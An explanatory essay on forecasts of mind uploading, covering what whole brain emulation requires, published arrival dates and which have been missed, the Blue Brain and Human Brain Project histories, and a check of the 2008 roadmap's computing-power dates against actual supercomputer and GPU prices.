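# Why Forecasts of Mind Uploading Keep Slipping, and What That Implies for AGI Timelines

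## What mind uploading requires and how forecasters date it

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for copying a brain into software. Researchers would scan a brain in fine detail, build a computer model from the scan and run it. The model would behave as the brain did because it would work the same way inside. Emulating a particular person's brain is popularly called mind uploading. Nobody has yet emulated any animal to that standard, not even a worm with 302 neurons, but people have been predicting dates for human emulation for decades.

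The literature on mind uploading is small. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) argued that uploading might arrive before anyone could write human-level artificial intelligence from scratch. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) turned the discussions of a 2007 Oxford workshop into a technical roadmap, *Whole Brain Emulation*. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues) reviewed the field again and kept the roadmap's central definitions, so the two are fairly easy to compare.

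### Neurons, synapses and five organisms

Brains process information mainly through neurons, cells that receive signals from other cells and send their own. In most animals, neurons send signals as short electrical pulses called spikes. A synapse is the junction where one neuron acts on another. The gap it bridges is 20 to 30 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) wide, according to Schons's *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*. Brains learn largely by changing their synapses, a process neuroscientists call plasticity.

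Most work towards emulation uses four animals as stepping stones to the human brain.

| Organism | Neurons | Volume |
|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | 0.002 mm³ (whole body) |
| Larval zebrafish | about 100,000 | 0.08 mm³ |
| Adult fruit fly | about 140,000 | 0.04 mm³ |
| Mouse | about 70 million | 420–460 mm³ |
| Human | 86 billion | about 1.2 million mm³ |

Counts vary a little between authors, but the jumps between species matter more than the exact figures. Zanichelli and colleagues list 300 neurons for the worm and 130,000 to 140,000 for the fly's brain. The number of neurons grows about 460-fold from worm to fly, 500-fold from fly to mouse, and another 1,200-fold from mouse to human. Synapses are far more numerous, with over 50 million in the fly's brain and an estimated 164 trillion in the human neocortex alone.

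### Emulation and simulation

Sandberg and Bostrom took the word "emulation" from computing, where one machine can run another's programs by reproducing its low-level functions, and applied it to brains. A simulation only has to match a system's outputs, while an emulation must also reproduce the internal cause-and-effect dynamics that produce them, at a chosen level of detail.

Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a large language model (a program such as ChatGPT that learns to continue text) trained on someone's diary. The model learns the diarist's style and opinions and can write convincing new entries. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make something up. An emulation of the diarist's brain would retrieve the memory or report that it had none. More training on the same diary would not help the model much, because the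 diary contains far less information than is needed to specify the diarist's brain.

Schons, who led the 2025 report, makes the same point in the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, calling language models "brain simulators" that lack the brain's architecture. So a chatbot that passes for a dead relative is not an early form of upload, and its arrival would not make a forecast of uploading correct.

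The roadmap also defines simulation and emulation formally. Suppose a system's state x changes by a rule f under inputs I, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and its outputs are O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system simulates it if, starting from nearly the same state and receiving the same inputs, it produces the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the original if its update rule is also f, up to a relabelling of the states. Taken strictly, these definitions rule out chaotic systems, in which tiny initial differences grow until the two runs diverge, and even three neurons can behave chaotically. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a looser standard, in which the model's errors are smaller than the brain's own noise, so that the model behaves as the original might have.

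A brain emulation can be species-generic or individual. A species-generic emulation shows the full range of behaviour and learning typical of the species. An individual emulation resembles one particular brain more than any other and keeps most of its memories and skills. Researchers could test directly whether memories carry over by training a snail, scanning it and seeing whether the emulation still responds as trained. The generic kind is easier in at least one way, because researchers can pool measurements from many animals, whereas the details that make up one person's memories have to come from that person's brain.

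The roadmap lists, but does not try to answer, the questions of whether such a copy would have experiences and whether it would *be* the person. Both matter a good deal to people who might want to be uploaded. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025) reports the views of practitioners of biostasis, the preservation of people in the hope of reviving them later, on whether emulation could count as genuine revival. The answer may depend on the fidelity of the emulation and perhaps on the hardware. "The first human emulation" and "uploading me" are therefore different events, and the forecast date for the second should normally be later.

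### From a living brain to a running model

Recording has to come first, because it needs a living brain. Electrodes record single spikes with millisecond precision, but from a few thousand neurons at most. Calcium imaging, which relies on proteins that glow when a neuron is active, has reached about a million neurons in the mouse cortex, but at two frames a second, too slow to separate spikes. Zanichelli and colleagues found no animal in which anyone had recorded individual spikes from more than 90% of the brain's neurons at once. Modellers use these recordings to set the model's parameters and later to check its predictions.

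Mapping a brain's structure destroys the brain. Technicians fix the tissue chemically, cut it into slices some tens of nanometres thick and image them, usually with an electron microscope. Software aligns the images and traces each neuron from slice to slice. The result is a connectome, a complete map of which neurons connect to which. The software sometimes splits one neuron in two or merges two into one, so people have to proofread the tracing to find and correct these errors. Schons estimates that proofreading takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fly neuron and 40 hours or more for a complex mouse neuron. Newer methods aim to reduce this work. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* describes protein "barcodes", developed by the nonprofit E11 Bio, that make each neuron light up in a distinct colour.

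To simulate a brain from its connectome, modellers must also specify how strongly each synapse acts, how readily each neuron fires, and how both change with use. According to Schons, a single detailed neuron model can easily have 50,000 such parameters. *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics* (Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2026) explains why they are so hard to determine. Synapses that look alike can behave differently, and electron microscopy reveals little of the chemistry that would tell them apart. Inferring the parameters from recorded activity is also difficult because many different settings produce the same activity, and more data alone does not remove the ambiguity.

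As a remedy, Kording and colleagues propose training a machine-learning system on pieces of tissue with both detailed molecular images and measured responses to deliberate disturbances. The system would learn to predict a synapse's or neuron's parameters from its image, and researchers could then apply it to brains too large to record. Kording and colleagues think automated experiments are approaching the necessary scale, and they name the retina as a test case where failure would end the programme. The paired training data do not yet exist. The 2008 roadmap listed "parameter estimation" as one of twenty required capabilities.

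The finished model also needs a body, real or virtual, because people cut off from sensation or movement develop intellectual and perceptual deficits within days. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore connect the brain model to a simulated environment through a body simulator, which turns motor signals into movement and sends sensations back. A crude body might be enough at first, but some learned control of movement is stored in the spinal cord, so an emulation with a generic spinal cord might need months of subjective time to relearn how to move.

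In the last step, researchers check the model by comparing its activity with recordings they did not use to fit it, and its behaviour with the animal's. In the embodied Turing test, an observer tries to tell the virtual animal's behaviour from a recording of the real one. Schons reports that all current models fail this test and are trivial to tell apart from the real animal.

### How much detail, and how much understanding

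How hard this is depends on how detailed the model must be. Sandberg and Bostrom define eleven levels of detail, adapted from a list the neuroscientist John Fiala introduced at the workshop. From level 4 onward, each level includes everything in the previous one and adds more.

| Level | What the model represents |
|---|---|
| 1 | Information processing in the abstract, as in classic AI |
| 2 | Brain regions and the links between them |
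| 3 | Average activity of neurons or groups of neurons |
| 4 | Spiking neurons and the changing states of synapses |
| 5 | Ion channels, currents and voltages in the parts of each cell |
| 6 | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and metabolites |
| 7 | Concentrations of proteins, and gene expression |
| 8 | States of protein complexes |
| 9 | Where those complexes sit inside the cell |
| 10 | Random behaviour of single molecules |
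| 11 | Quantum interactions |

More detailed models need more computing power and data, while simpler ones need more understanding, because the modeller has to know what can safely be left out. In an informal poll, most of the workshop's participants chose levels 4 to 6, which they thought would require scanning at 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres. Two participants hoped that coarser models would be enough, and two suspected that early emulations might need elements from levels 8 or 9. Every later estimate depends on this choice, and an informal poll at one workshop is weak support for it. Nobody has settled the question since, and Zanichelli and colleagues still list the necessary level of biological detail as a central open question.

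The ladder rests on the hypothesis that one can copy a brain without understanding it as a whole, which is what makes emulation look feasible at all. Hanson compared this to porting software to a new machine, which a programmer who knows the language can do without understanding how the program works. Likewise, if researchers know how each small unit of the brain changes state in response to its neighbours, and have a full inventory of the units and their connections, the behaviour of the whole should follow. Sandberg and Bostrom adopt the same idea but add that researchers would still need some understanding of function, if only to know which data to collect and whether the result is right.

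The hypothesis holds only if there is a level below which the details stop mattering, a property called scale separation. One can emulate a computer chip's logic without modelling its electrons, but coarse models of turbulent fluids fail because those fluids lack scale separation. For brains, the evidence is mixed. Hanson argued that brain states are stable against small disturbances, so a "good enough" model of each unit should exist. But experimenters have swayed an animal's sensory decisions by stimulating a single neuron, which shows that very small causes sometimes have large effects. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that whole brain emulation is infeasible if no suitable level exists. The worm is an obvious animal in which to look for such a level, because it has few neurons and its wiring has long been known.

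### Turning requirements into a date

The basic forecast follows from the list of steps. The forecaster picks a level of detail and works out what it demands in scanning resolution, storage, processing speed and so on. For each requirement there is, ideally, a historical trend to extend until it meets the demand. Emulation needs all of them together, so the forecast is the latest of the resulting dates:

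arrival date = max(date for scanning, date for interpretation, date for running the model)

If, to use invented dates, computers were ready in 2030, microscopes in 2045 and methods for setting parameters in 2070, the forecast date would be 2070, and cheaper chips would not change it. Sandberg and Bostrom describe a date calculated this way as the *earliest* time at which the resources for an emulation would exist at a given price. It holds only if the trends continue and somebody pays for the work. Sandberg's *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014) later replaced the single dates with random draws to get a spread of possible arrival times.

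Some trends are much easier to extend than others. Computing has a mass market that drives it regardless of demand for brain emulation, and its record is long and regular, so the roadmap could date the hardware for each level. Microscopy depends instead on research budgets. Reading synapse types and parameters off images has few users outside emulation, and Sandberg and Bostrom put it among the technologies hardest to forecast. They also doubted that money could speed up neuroscientific understanding as readily as it can buy more microscopes or processors. Forecasters who extend only existing trends will therefore tend to leave out the requirement most likely to be met last, and predict too early a date.

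### Why compare these forecasts with forecasts of AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do the full range of human cognitive work, though forecasters differ on the exact definition. A common way to date it is to estimate how many arithmetic operations (FLOP) it would take to train such a system, or how many per second (FLOP/s) to run it, and then extend the trends in computing to see when that much will be affordable. These compute-based forecasts often use the human brain as a yardstick. They resemble the calculation for uploading, but AGI has fewer requirements. It needs no scanned brain or connectome, and engineers may build it in any way that works. They still need enough computing power and the knowledge of how to use it. Sandberg and Bostrom thought emulation was easier to forecast than AI because emulation had a well-defined goal, while AI had no clear measure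 of the distance left to go. A compute-based forecast uses computing power as that measure, and so assumes that researchers will learn how to build AGI not long after the hardware is available. Hanson's 1994 scenario assumed the opposite, that computers might match the brain's power well before anyone knew how to program human-level intelligence into them.

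## The published dates and which have been missed

Published dates for a complete human brain emulation range from 2019 to 2125. A date counts as missed only if it has passed without its milestone. Most of the famous dates are still in the future, and several of those depend on conditions such as funding or continued growth in computing power. People often leave out these conditions when they repeat the dates.

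### What the forecasters predicted

Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist, has published the best-known dates, and none of those for uploading has passed. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) describes a 2099 in which software-based people far outnumber those who still think with neurons. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he called the end of the 2030s a conservative projection for successful uploading. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he expects tiny robots to be able to copy a living person's memories and personality by the early 2040s. His 2045 date, which journalists often connect with uploading, is for the "singularity", a much broader transformation of human capability through AI.

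The 2045 Initiative, founded by the Russian media entrepreneur Dmitry Itskov, is named after the same year. Smithsonian Magazine's *Building a Human Brain* reports that Itskov told a Moscow conference in 2012 that surgeons would move a human brain into a synthetic body within ten years, and that a hologram-like body would host an artificial brain in about thirty. The initiative's roadmap scheduled the transfer of a personality into an artificial brain, the most important step for uploading, between 2030 and 2035. The brain transplant is overdue, but the uploading dates have not yet passed.

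Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne (EPFL), set a much shorter deadline. In *Supercomputing the brain's secrets*, a talk at TEDGlobal in Oxford on 22 July 2009, he said the mission was to build "a detailed, realistic computer model of the human brain". Ed Yong, writing in the *Atlantic* on the talk's tenth anniversary, quotes Markram as saying "We can do it within 10 years" (*The Human Brain Project Hasn't Lived Up to Its Promise*, 2019), and Fildes reported the same deadline for the BBC in *Artificial brain '10 years away'*. Markram added that if the work succeeded, a hologram would come to TED and talk to the audience. He attached no condition to the deadline except "if we do succeed".

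Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap is harder to classify because its date, "before mid-century", covers only when the computer hardware will be ready and leaves open when the scans and parameters will be. The date comes at the end of the chapter on computer requirements, where Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that human emulation should be possible by then if electrophysiological models (level 5 on their ladder of detail) are enough. Emulations of simple mammals would be possible one to two decades earlier. For a budget of $1 million, they estimated that the necessary computing power would be available in 2033 on the trend in supercomputers and in 2068 on the slower trend in ordinary computers. A $1 billion project would bring the later date forward by 19 years, to 2049.

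Other authors have picked years without quite predicting them. In *The prospects of whole brain emulation within the next half-century*, Eth, Foust and Whale (2013) asked whether emulation was plausible by 2063, which was simply fifty years away. Sandberg's 2014 model gave emulation a significant chance of arriving before 2064, if it is feasible at all.

Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, put the question to neuroscientists. Between August and October 2024 they emailed people who had published on engrams, the physical traces of memories in the brain, and people whose addresses appeared in abstracts from COSYNE, a computational neuroscience conference. They got 33 replies from 273 working addresses in the engram group (12.1%) and 279 from 3,830 in the conference group (7.3%). Of these 312 people, 230 answered every mandatory question. With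 response rates this low, the sample may not represent the field. But the invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, so uploading enthusiasts had no special reason to take part, and everyone who finished received a $20 or $75 gift card.

The survey defined emulation much as the 2008 roadmap did, but required behaviour indistinguishable from the original's. Respondents then gave the years by which they were 10%, 50% and 90% confident that someone would have emulated at least one member of each species. Their median answers were:

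| Species | 10% confident | 50% confident | 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

These years are approximate, because respondents had to choose the nearest option from a list that went up in tens from 2025 to 2095 and then jumped to 2125, 2150, 2200 and "Never". Someone who expected human emulation in 2112 and someone who expected it in 2135 would both have picked 2125. Some respondents also commented that "emulation" was ambiguous, despite the definition. Still, the typical respondent expected human emulation well after 2100, and only about one in ten gave it less than a 10% chance of ever happening.

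Forecasters on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, expect the first full emulation of a human brain about fifty years earlier than the neuroscientists do. In October 2025, the median of 173 forecasters was November 2073, with a range from January 2042 to 2207, on a question linked from Metaculus' *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route to human-level digital* (2016). That range includes both the neuroscientists' median of 2125 and the most optimistic dates from recent years.

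The most recent dates come from Schons's 2026 essay for Asimov Press. Schons expects an accurate emulation of a brain with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fruit fly's or a larval zebrafish's, within three to eight years. If that works, a convincing mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. Schons calls these timelines optimistic and says the mouse could easily take ten years longer and the human 20 to 50 years longer, which could delay human emulation until the late 2090s. All these dates are for generic emulations, and Schons gives none for copying a particular person.

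| Who | When said | Milestone | Date given | Conditions | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markram | 2009 | Detailed model of a human brain | 2019 | None beyond "if we do succeed" | Missed |
| Itskov | 2012 | Human brain transplanted into a synthetic body | About 2022 | None reported | Missed |
| Markram | About 2013 | Human brain simulated at cellular level | About 2023 | Human Brain Project goes ahead, as it did | Missed |
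| 2045 Initiative | 2012 | Personality transferred to an artificial brain | 2030–2035 | None stated | Not yet due |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | Successful uploading | End of the 2030s | None; treats exponential progress as given | Not yet due |
| Kurzweil | 2024 | Living person's memories and personality copied | Early 2040s | None; treats exponential progress as given | Not yet due |
| Itskov | 2012 | Artificial brain in a hologram-like body | About 2042 | None reported | Not yet due |
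| Metaculus | October 2025 | Human brain emulated in full | 2073 (median) | None | Not yet due |
| Kurzweil | 1999 | Software-based people in the majority | 2099 | None; treats exponential progress as given | Not yet due |
| Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues | 2024 | Worm, mouse and human emulations | 2045, 2065, 2125 (medians) | None | Not yet due |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | 2008 | Human emulation possible, as far as hardware goes | Before mid-century | Level 5 is enough; hardware trends continue | Conditional |
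| Sandberg | 2014 | Human emulation | Significant chance before 2064 | Emulation is feasible | Conditional |
| Schons | 2026 | Emulation of a brain with under a million neurons | 2029–2034 | Funding of about $100 million; better data | Conditional |
| Schons | 2026 | Generic mouse emulation | 2030s, perhaps ten years later | Success with a smaller brain; about $1 billion | Conditional |
| Schons | 2026 | Generic human emulation | Late 2040s, perhaps 20 to 50 years later | Success with a smaller brain; tens of billions of dollars | Conditional |

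### How far the dates have slipped

Both missed dates for a whole human brain come from Markram, and most of the well-known dates for that milestone have not arrived yet. These dates are therefore much weaker evidence that uploading forecasts keep slipping than the popularity of that idea suggests. The record is worse for intermediate steps, such as emulating the worm or mapping larger brains, which later sections cover.

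The published dates come from different forecasters predicting different milestones, so they can't be read as one forecast that moves over time. In the order they were announced, the dates are the end of the 2030s (2005), 2019 (2009), 2064 (2014), 2125 (2024) and the late 2040s (2026). Markram promised a detailed cellular model, Sandberg and Bostrom dated the hardware, the surveyed neuroscientists considered a copy that behaves exactly like the original, and Kurzweil means the transfer of a particular person. One forecaster could expect all four milestones and reasonably date them decades apart.

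It is fairer to compare each forecaster's earlier and later predictions. Kurzweil's date slipped by a few years between 2005 and 2024, but over those nineteen years the remaining wait roughly halved, from more than thirty years to less than twenty. Markram fits the popular complaint better. Markram's deadline was ten years away in 2009 and again ten years away around 2013, and when Yong asked in 2019, Markram offered no new one. Schons became more optimistic, going from finding the idea absurd in 2023 to finding it plausible within a few decades, mainly because methods for mapping brains had improved.

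Some of the dates still to come already look unlikely to be met. To meet the date Kurzweil gave in 2005, someone would have to upload a human within about thirteen years. Schons, an optimist about emulation, expects at best an emulation of a generic mouse by then, and the median neuroscientist surveyed gave human emulation only a 10% chance by 2075. If Schons and the neuroscientists are roughly right, many more dates will be missed in the 2030s and 2040s.

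### Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project

Markram is the one forecaster who received large sums of money to try to make his forecast come true. His promise involved two projects, which people often confuse. The Blue Brain Project was a Swiss programme that he founded at EPFL in 2005 and led until it closed in 2024. The Human Brain Project was a much larger European collaboration that ran from 2013 to 2023. Markram also founded it, but he led only its first phase.

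Blue Brain came first, and Markram based his argument for the ten-year deadline on it. In the 2009 talk, he described four years of work on a small part of a rodent's brain as a proof of concept, which the team would now scale up to the human brain. This treats the remaining work mainly as a matter of size. Critics doubted that from the start, because neuroscientists did not know, and still don't, many of the facts needed to build such a model, including how neurons cooperate and how memories form. Six years after the talk, Blue Brain published a simulation of about 30,000 rat neurons.

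By then Markram had won support on a far larger scale. On 28 January 2013 the European Commission chose the Human Brain Project as one of its two "flagship" research programmes. McGill University's *The Human Brain Project winner of the largest European scientific funding competition* described a ten-year plan for more than 80 institutions to rebuild the brain "piece by piece" in supercomputer simulations, at an estimated cost of €1.19 billion. Miryam Naddaf's 2023 Scientific American article *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer* says Markram again promised a cellular-level simulation of the human brain within a decade.

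The grant agreement was more cautious. According to its summary on CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, the partners would use computing to understand the brain and its diseases "and ultimately to emulate its computational capabilities", but they gave no date for the emulation. For the first phase, they agreed to build early versions of six computing platforms, for purposes such as brain simulation, medical data and robotics. Markram's public promise therefore differed from the project's formal obligations from the beginning, which explains much of the later disagreement about whether the project failed.

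Neuroscientists protested against the Human Brain Project within a year of its launch. In 2014 Markram and the two other members of the executive committee cut a large part of the project's research on cognition, which removed 18 laboratories. On 7 July more than 150 scientists published the *Open message to the European Commission concerning the Human Brain Project* (2014). They called the project's approach overly narrow, criticised its management and asked for a transparent review. If the Commission refused, they wanted it to spend the money on grants to individual researchers, and they pledged not to apply for the project's partner funding. Almost 800 people eventually signed.

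The signatories agreed that the goals of brain research deserved a significant collective investment but did not believe this project would reach them. Zach Mainen, a neuroscientist in Portugal who signed the letter, said in Scientific American's *Neuroscientists Threaten to Boycott the Human Brain Project* that, contrary to its advertising, the project was a narrow computing effort without "a realistic plan for understanding brain function". The letter put the funding at about €50 million a year from the Commission and another €50 million a year for partner projects, largely from national governments. Markram attributed the conflict to a dispute over how to divide the funds and to colleagues who were not ready to unite behind a single vision.

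The critics largely won. In February 2015 the project's board voted to replace the three-person executive committee with a larger body, and in March a 27-member mediation committee published its recommendations. *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024) summarises them: the mediators wanted fewer activities, the return of cognitive research, and concrete objectives that the project could achieve in the time it had. They also asked it to communicate its mission "clearly and faithfully". The project accepted all this and shifted mainly to building shared data and software for neuroscience, and nobody there was seriously trying to meet Markram's deadline after that.

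The project also received less than the €1 billion it was promised. Scientific American puts the total at €607 million, of which €406 million came from the EU, while Pipa and colleagues describe the whole €607 million as EU funding. More than 500 scientists produced over 3,000 publications and an atlas of about 200 brain regions, including six previously unknown ones. They modelled one region of the hippocampus, a structure important for memory, with about 5 million neurons and 40 billion synapses. They also built personalised brain models to help surgeons find where epileptic seizures start, and began testing these in a trial with 356 patients. The main legacy is EBRAINS, an online platform for brain data and simulation tools. In March 2023 the Commission turned down a request for €38 million to keep it running, then reopened the call and granted that sum in January 2024, for work until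 2026.

Whether the project succeeded depends on which promise it is judged by. Pipa and colleagues, an expert panel writing for the Commission, judged it a success at building research infrastructure. It had exceeded nine of its 15 performance targets, particularly those for how many institutions used EBRAINS and contributed to it. It failed completely to deliver what Markram had promised, and the panel itself wrote that connecting the brain's smallest parts to behaviour "is still in its early phase". Some insiders were disappointed even when they judged it by more modest standards. Yves Frégnac, a cognitive scientist on the project, told Scientific American, "I don't see the brain; I see bits of the brain."

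Blue Brain continued with Swiss federal funding and closed in 2024 with the words "mission accomplished". By then, its stated aim was the first biologically detailed digital reconstruction and simulation of the mouse brain. The project's *Press Resources* list 70 million modelled neurons and 88 billion synapses, a substantial piece of engineering that took about 18 million lines of code. But according to its *Next Steps and Mission Accomplished*, the models capture average information about neurons and their connections rather than copying any specific brain, and the team could reconstruct only parts of human brains. The project's list of achievements covers building and running simulated tissue, but does not include a virtual mouse that behaves like a mouse. Since 2025, an independent foundation has offered the tools to other researchers.

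Markram told Yong that "political resistance" to the project had slowed the work considerably. This probably explains part of the delay, since the protest did end the Human Brain Project's focus on simulation. But Blue Brain kept its own funding and its founder for almost twenty years, and still only produced a model of a mouse brain built from averages. Most of that model is detailed, but it is simplified in the areas that scientists know less about. This suggests that Markram would have missed the deadline even without the protest, because scientists didn't know enough about the brain.

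Computing power cannot have been the only obstacle either. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China ran a simulation with all 86 billion neurons of a human brain. As Schons explains in Asimov Press, they had to guess at the connections between neurons from an MRI scan far too coarse to show single cells. The model's wiring is therefore wrong, and it does not fulfil Markram's promise, even belatedly.

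Some neuroscientists objected to the goal itself. Markram told Yong that the simulation was meant to let scientists test hypotheses without experimenting on animals. Grace Lindsay, who models brains, replied that this was circular, because researchers would first need very advanced knowledge of the brain to build the simulation. Scientists in the Human Brain Project argued that large simulations were probably indispensable for understanding how single neurons produce the behaviour of whole systems, much as forecasters use local physics to predict the world's weather. Adrienne Fairhall, a neuroscientist with a background in physics, rejected the comparison. She said that weather is not about anything, whereas a brain takes in information about the world and moves a body, so a simulated brain without eyes or limbs would miss what the tissue is for. Even if Lindsay and Fairhall are right, their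 objections show only that a human simulation would be a poor research tool at this stage, not that it would be impossible to build.

### Incentives for early dates

An early date can help raise money. Timothy O'Leary, a computational neuroscientist who was not part of the Human Brain Project, told Scientific American that it might not have won its funding without "some kind of ridiculously ambitious goal". The sequence of events fits this. Markram announced the deadline publicly in 2009, won the flagship competition in 2013, and signed a grant agreement that did not include the deadline.

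But Markram may have sincerely believed in the deadline, and he kept working on brain simulation long after it had become an embarrassment. Competitions for very large grants can produce early dates even when every applicant is honest, because the most optimistic applicants promise the most and so are more likely to win. The public then hears mainly from them.

Incentives may help to explain the ten-year promises, but not everyone with an incentive to promise early dates does so. Schons wants funders to spend about $100 million on small brains and eventually tens of billions on a human one, yet openly allows for decades of delay. Kendziorra, who co-wrote the neuroscientist survey, works at the European Biostasis Foundation, which promotes preserving people for later revival. The foundation would presumably welcome early dates for emulation, but the survey's median was 2125.

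Another suspected motive is the wish to live long enough to benefit. The writer Kevin Kelly named the Maes-Garreau law after Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, and the journalist Joel Garreau. It says that people predict a technology will arrive just before they would otherwise die. Uploading was the original example. According to Kelly, Maes looked up people who had publicly predicted that they could download their minds into computers, and found that their dates fell around the time each would turn seventy.

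In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested whether forecasters tend to predict that AI will arrive near the end of their own lives. From a collection of 257 predictions, they took the 95 that gave a date for human-level AI and compared each date with the forecaster's life expectancy. The dates did not cluster around the end of the forecasters' lives. Instead, more than a third fell roughly 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, and experts and non-experts showed much the same pattern. The forecasters' own mortality therefore does not seem to explain the AI dates, though Armstrong and Sotala did not test forecasts of uploading, where the personal stake is more direct.

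The uploading dates in the table are too few and too obviously hand-picked to test the Maes-Garreau law properly, and individually they support it only weakly. Itskov would be in his mid-sixties in 2045, which fits. Kurzweil, born in 1948, would be about 91 at the end of the 2030s, which is later than an ordinary lifespan but fits someone who expects medicine to extend it. Markram was 57 when his ten-year deadline passed, so he could have chosen a later date and still expected to live to see it. Almost none of the surveyed neuroscientists can expect to be alive in 2125. The survey also provides slight evidence against wishful thinking. When Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked how likely it was that a well-preserved brain would retain readable memories, older respondents, who would need preservation soonest, tended to give slightly lower probabilities than younger ones.

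The 15-to-25-year pattern fits better. Kurzweil's 2024 date was about 17 years away when it appeared, the 2045 Initiative's date for transferring a personality was around 20 years away, and Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation is a little over 20. The pooled estimates are much longer, about 48 years on Metaculus and a century among the neuroscientists. With so few cases this is only a guess, but people who work for emulation or look forward to it may tend to choose dates near enough to justify starting now and far enough away to leave time for the work.

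## Computing power: what was forecast and what arrived

Computing power is the easiest part of an uploading forecast to check, because computers have prices and published speeds. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap gave two dates for each level of simulation detail, one from a fast trend in supercomputers and one from a slower trend in ordinary machines. The slow trend has roughly held, while the fast one was far too optimistic. Researchers have simulated as many neurons as a human brain contains, but this did not produce an emulation.

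### How the roadmap turned neurons into dates

Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap multiplies the number of elements a model must update by the operations per update and the updates per second. These elements are mostly synapses in a spiking network (level 4) and compartments in an electrophysiological model (level 5). Compartments are the short sections into which modellers divide a neuron so that voltage can differ along its branches. At level 5, the roadmap assumes 10¹⁵ compartments in a human brain, 1,000 operations per update and 10,000 updates a second, so a model that runs as fast as a living brain needs 10²² FLOP/s.

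The next step is to work out when a fixed budget will buy that much:

date = start year + (years per tenfold gain) × log₁₀(FLOP/s needed / FLOP/s the budget buys in the start year)

According to the roadmap's formula for commodity computers, $1 million bought about 2.3 × 10¹² FLOP/s in 2007 and would buy ten times as much every 6.4 years. At that rate, a spiking model that needed 10¹⁸ FLOP/s was 5.6 tenfold gains away, or about 36 years, which gives 2042. Supercomputers seemed to be improving much faster, with a tenfold gain every 3.7 years.

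| Level of detail | FLOP/s needed | Supercomputer trend, as published | Supercomputer trend, recalculated | Commodity trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4: Spiking network | 10¹⁸ | 2019 | 2026 | 2042 |
| 5: Electrophysiology | 10²² | 2033 | 2041 | 2068 |
| 6: Metabolome (adds the cell's small molecules) | 10²⁵ | 2044 | 2052 | 2087 |

All these dates are meant for a $1 million budget. A $1 billion budget is a thousand times larger, which is equivalent to three tenfold gains in computing power, so the roadmap subtracts about 19 years from the commodity dates and 11 from the supercomputer dates.

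The recalculated column corrects a mistake in the published supercomputer dates. Sandberg and Bostrom based them on Roadrunner, a Los Alamos machine that reached about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 2008 and cost about $100 million. The published dates are correct for a $100 million budget, but the table labels them as dates for $1 million. For $1 million, the roadmap's own price formula gives dates seven or eight years later. The spiking row also has a smaller error, since its listed quantities multiply to 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, not 10¹⁸.

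Sandberg and Bostrom were relaxed about errors of this size, since a factor of ten moves a date by only about five years. The level of detail in the simulation matters much more. Simulating electrophysiology takes 10,000 times as much computing power as simulating a spiking network, which adds about 15 years on one trend and 26 on the other.

### Checking the dates against real prices

El Capitan, an American supercomputer, runs at 1.74 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Zanichelli and colleagues put the typical cost of a leading supercomputer at $600 million. At that price, $1 million buys about 2.9 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Both speeds are for calculations with 64-bit numbers, the usual precision in scientific computing and in Linpack, the benchmark behind the roadmap's supercomputer figures.

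The 2019 date was missed by a wide margin. Even in 2024, when El Capitan came into service, $1 million bought less than a three-hundredth of the 10¹⁸ FLOP/s needed. The corrected budget of $100 million would have bought only 2.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s that year, less than a third of the requirement. The recalculated date of 2026 looks missed too, since prices would have had to fall more than 300-fold in two years for $1 million to be enough.

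The 2042 date is on course. For late 2024, the commodity formula predicts about 1.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per $1 million, roughly half of what El Capitan delivered. A further gain of roughly 300-fold at the roadmap's commodity rate would take about 16 years, which gives 2041. The price is only a typical one, but an error of a factor of two would move the date by only two years. Adjusting for inflation since 2007 would make the date about one year earlier.

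The result is similar for individual chips. The H100 is a graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip that does many calculations in parallel, and AI companies have bought it in very large numbers. Its general-purpose circuits reach about 6.7 × 10¹³ FLOP/s with 32-bit numbers. If it costs $30,000, $1 million buys 33 of them, which together reach about 2.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, close to the figure for El Capitan. With 16-bit numbers, each chip can reach about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which would raise the total to 3.3 × 10¹⁶. But that speed comes from circuits built to multiply dense tables of numbers, as AI models do, and a sparsely connected brain model makes little use of them. Even this generous total is about a thirtieth of what the 2019 date requires.

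The supercomputer trend failed badly in part because the roadmap used its 3.7-year figure as the rate at which a *fixed* budget would buy more computing power. The figure came from a list of the world's 500 fastest machines, which recorded their speed but not their price. Those machines were getting faster partly because each new one contained more processors, which cost more money. Between Roadrunner and El Capitan, FLOP/s per dollar rose about 280-fold in 16 years, or tenfold every 6.7 years, which is nearly the commodity rate. The growth of the largest machines also slowed, to a tenfold gain about every five years. Sandberg and Bostrom had warned that energy, cooling and space might limit the addition of processors.

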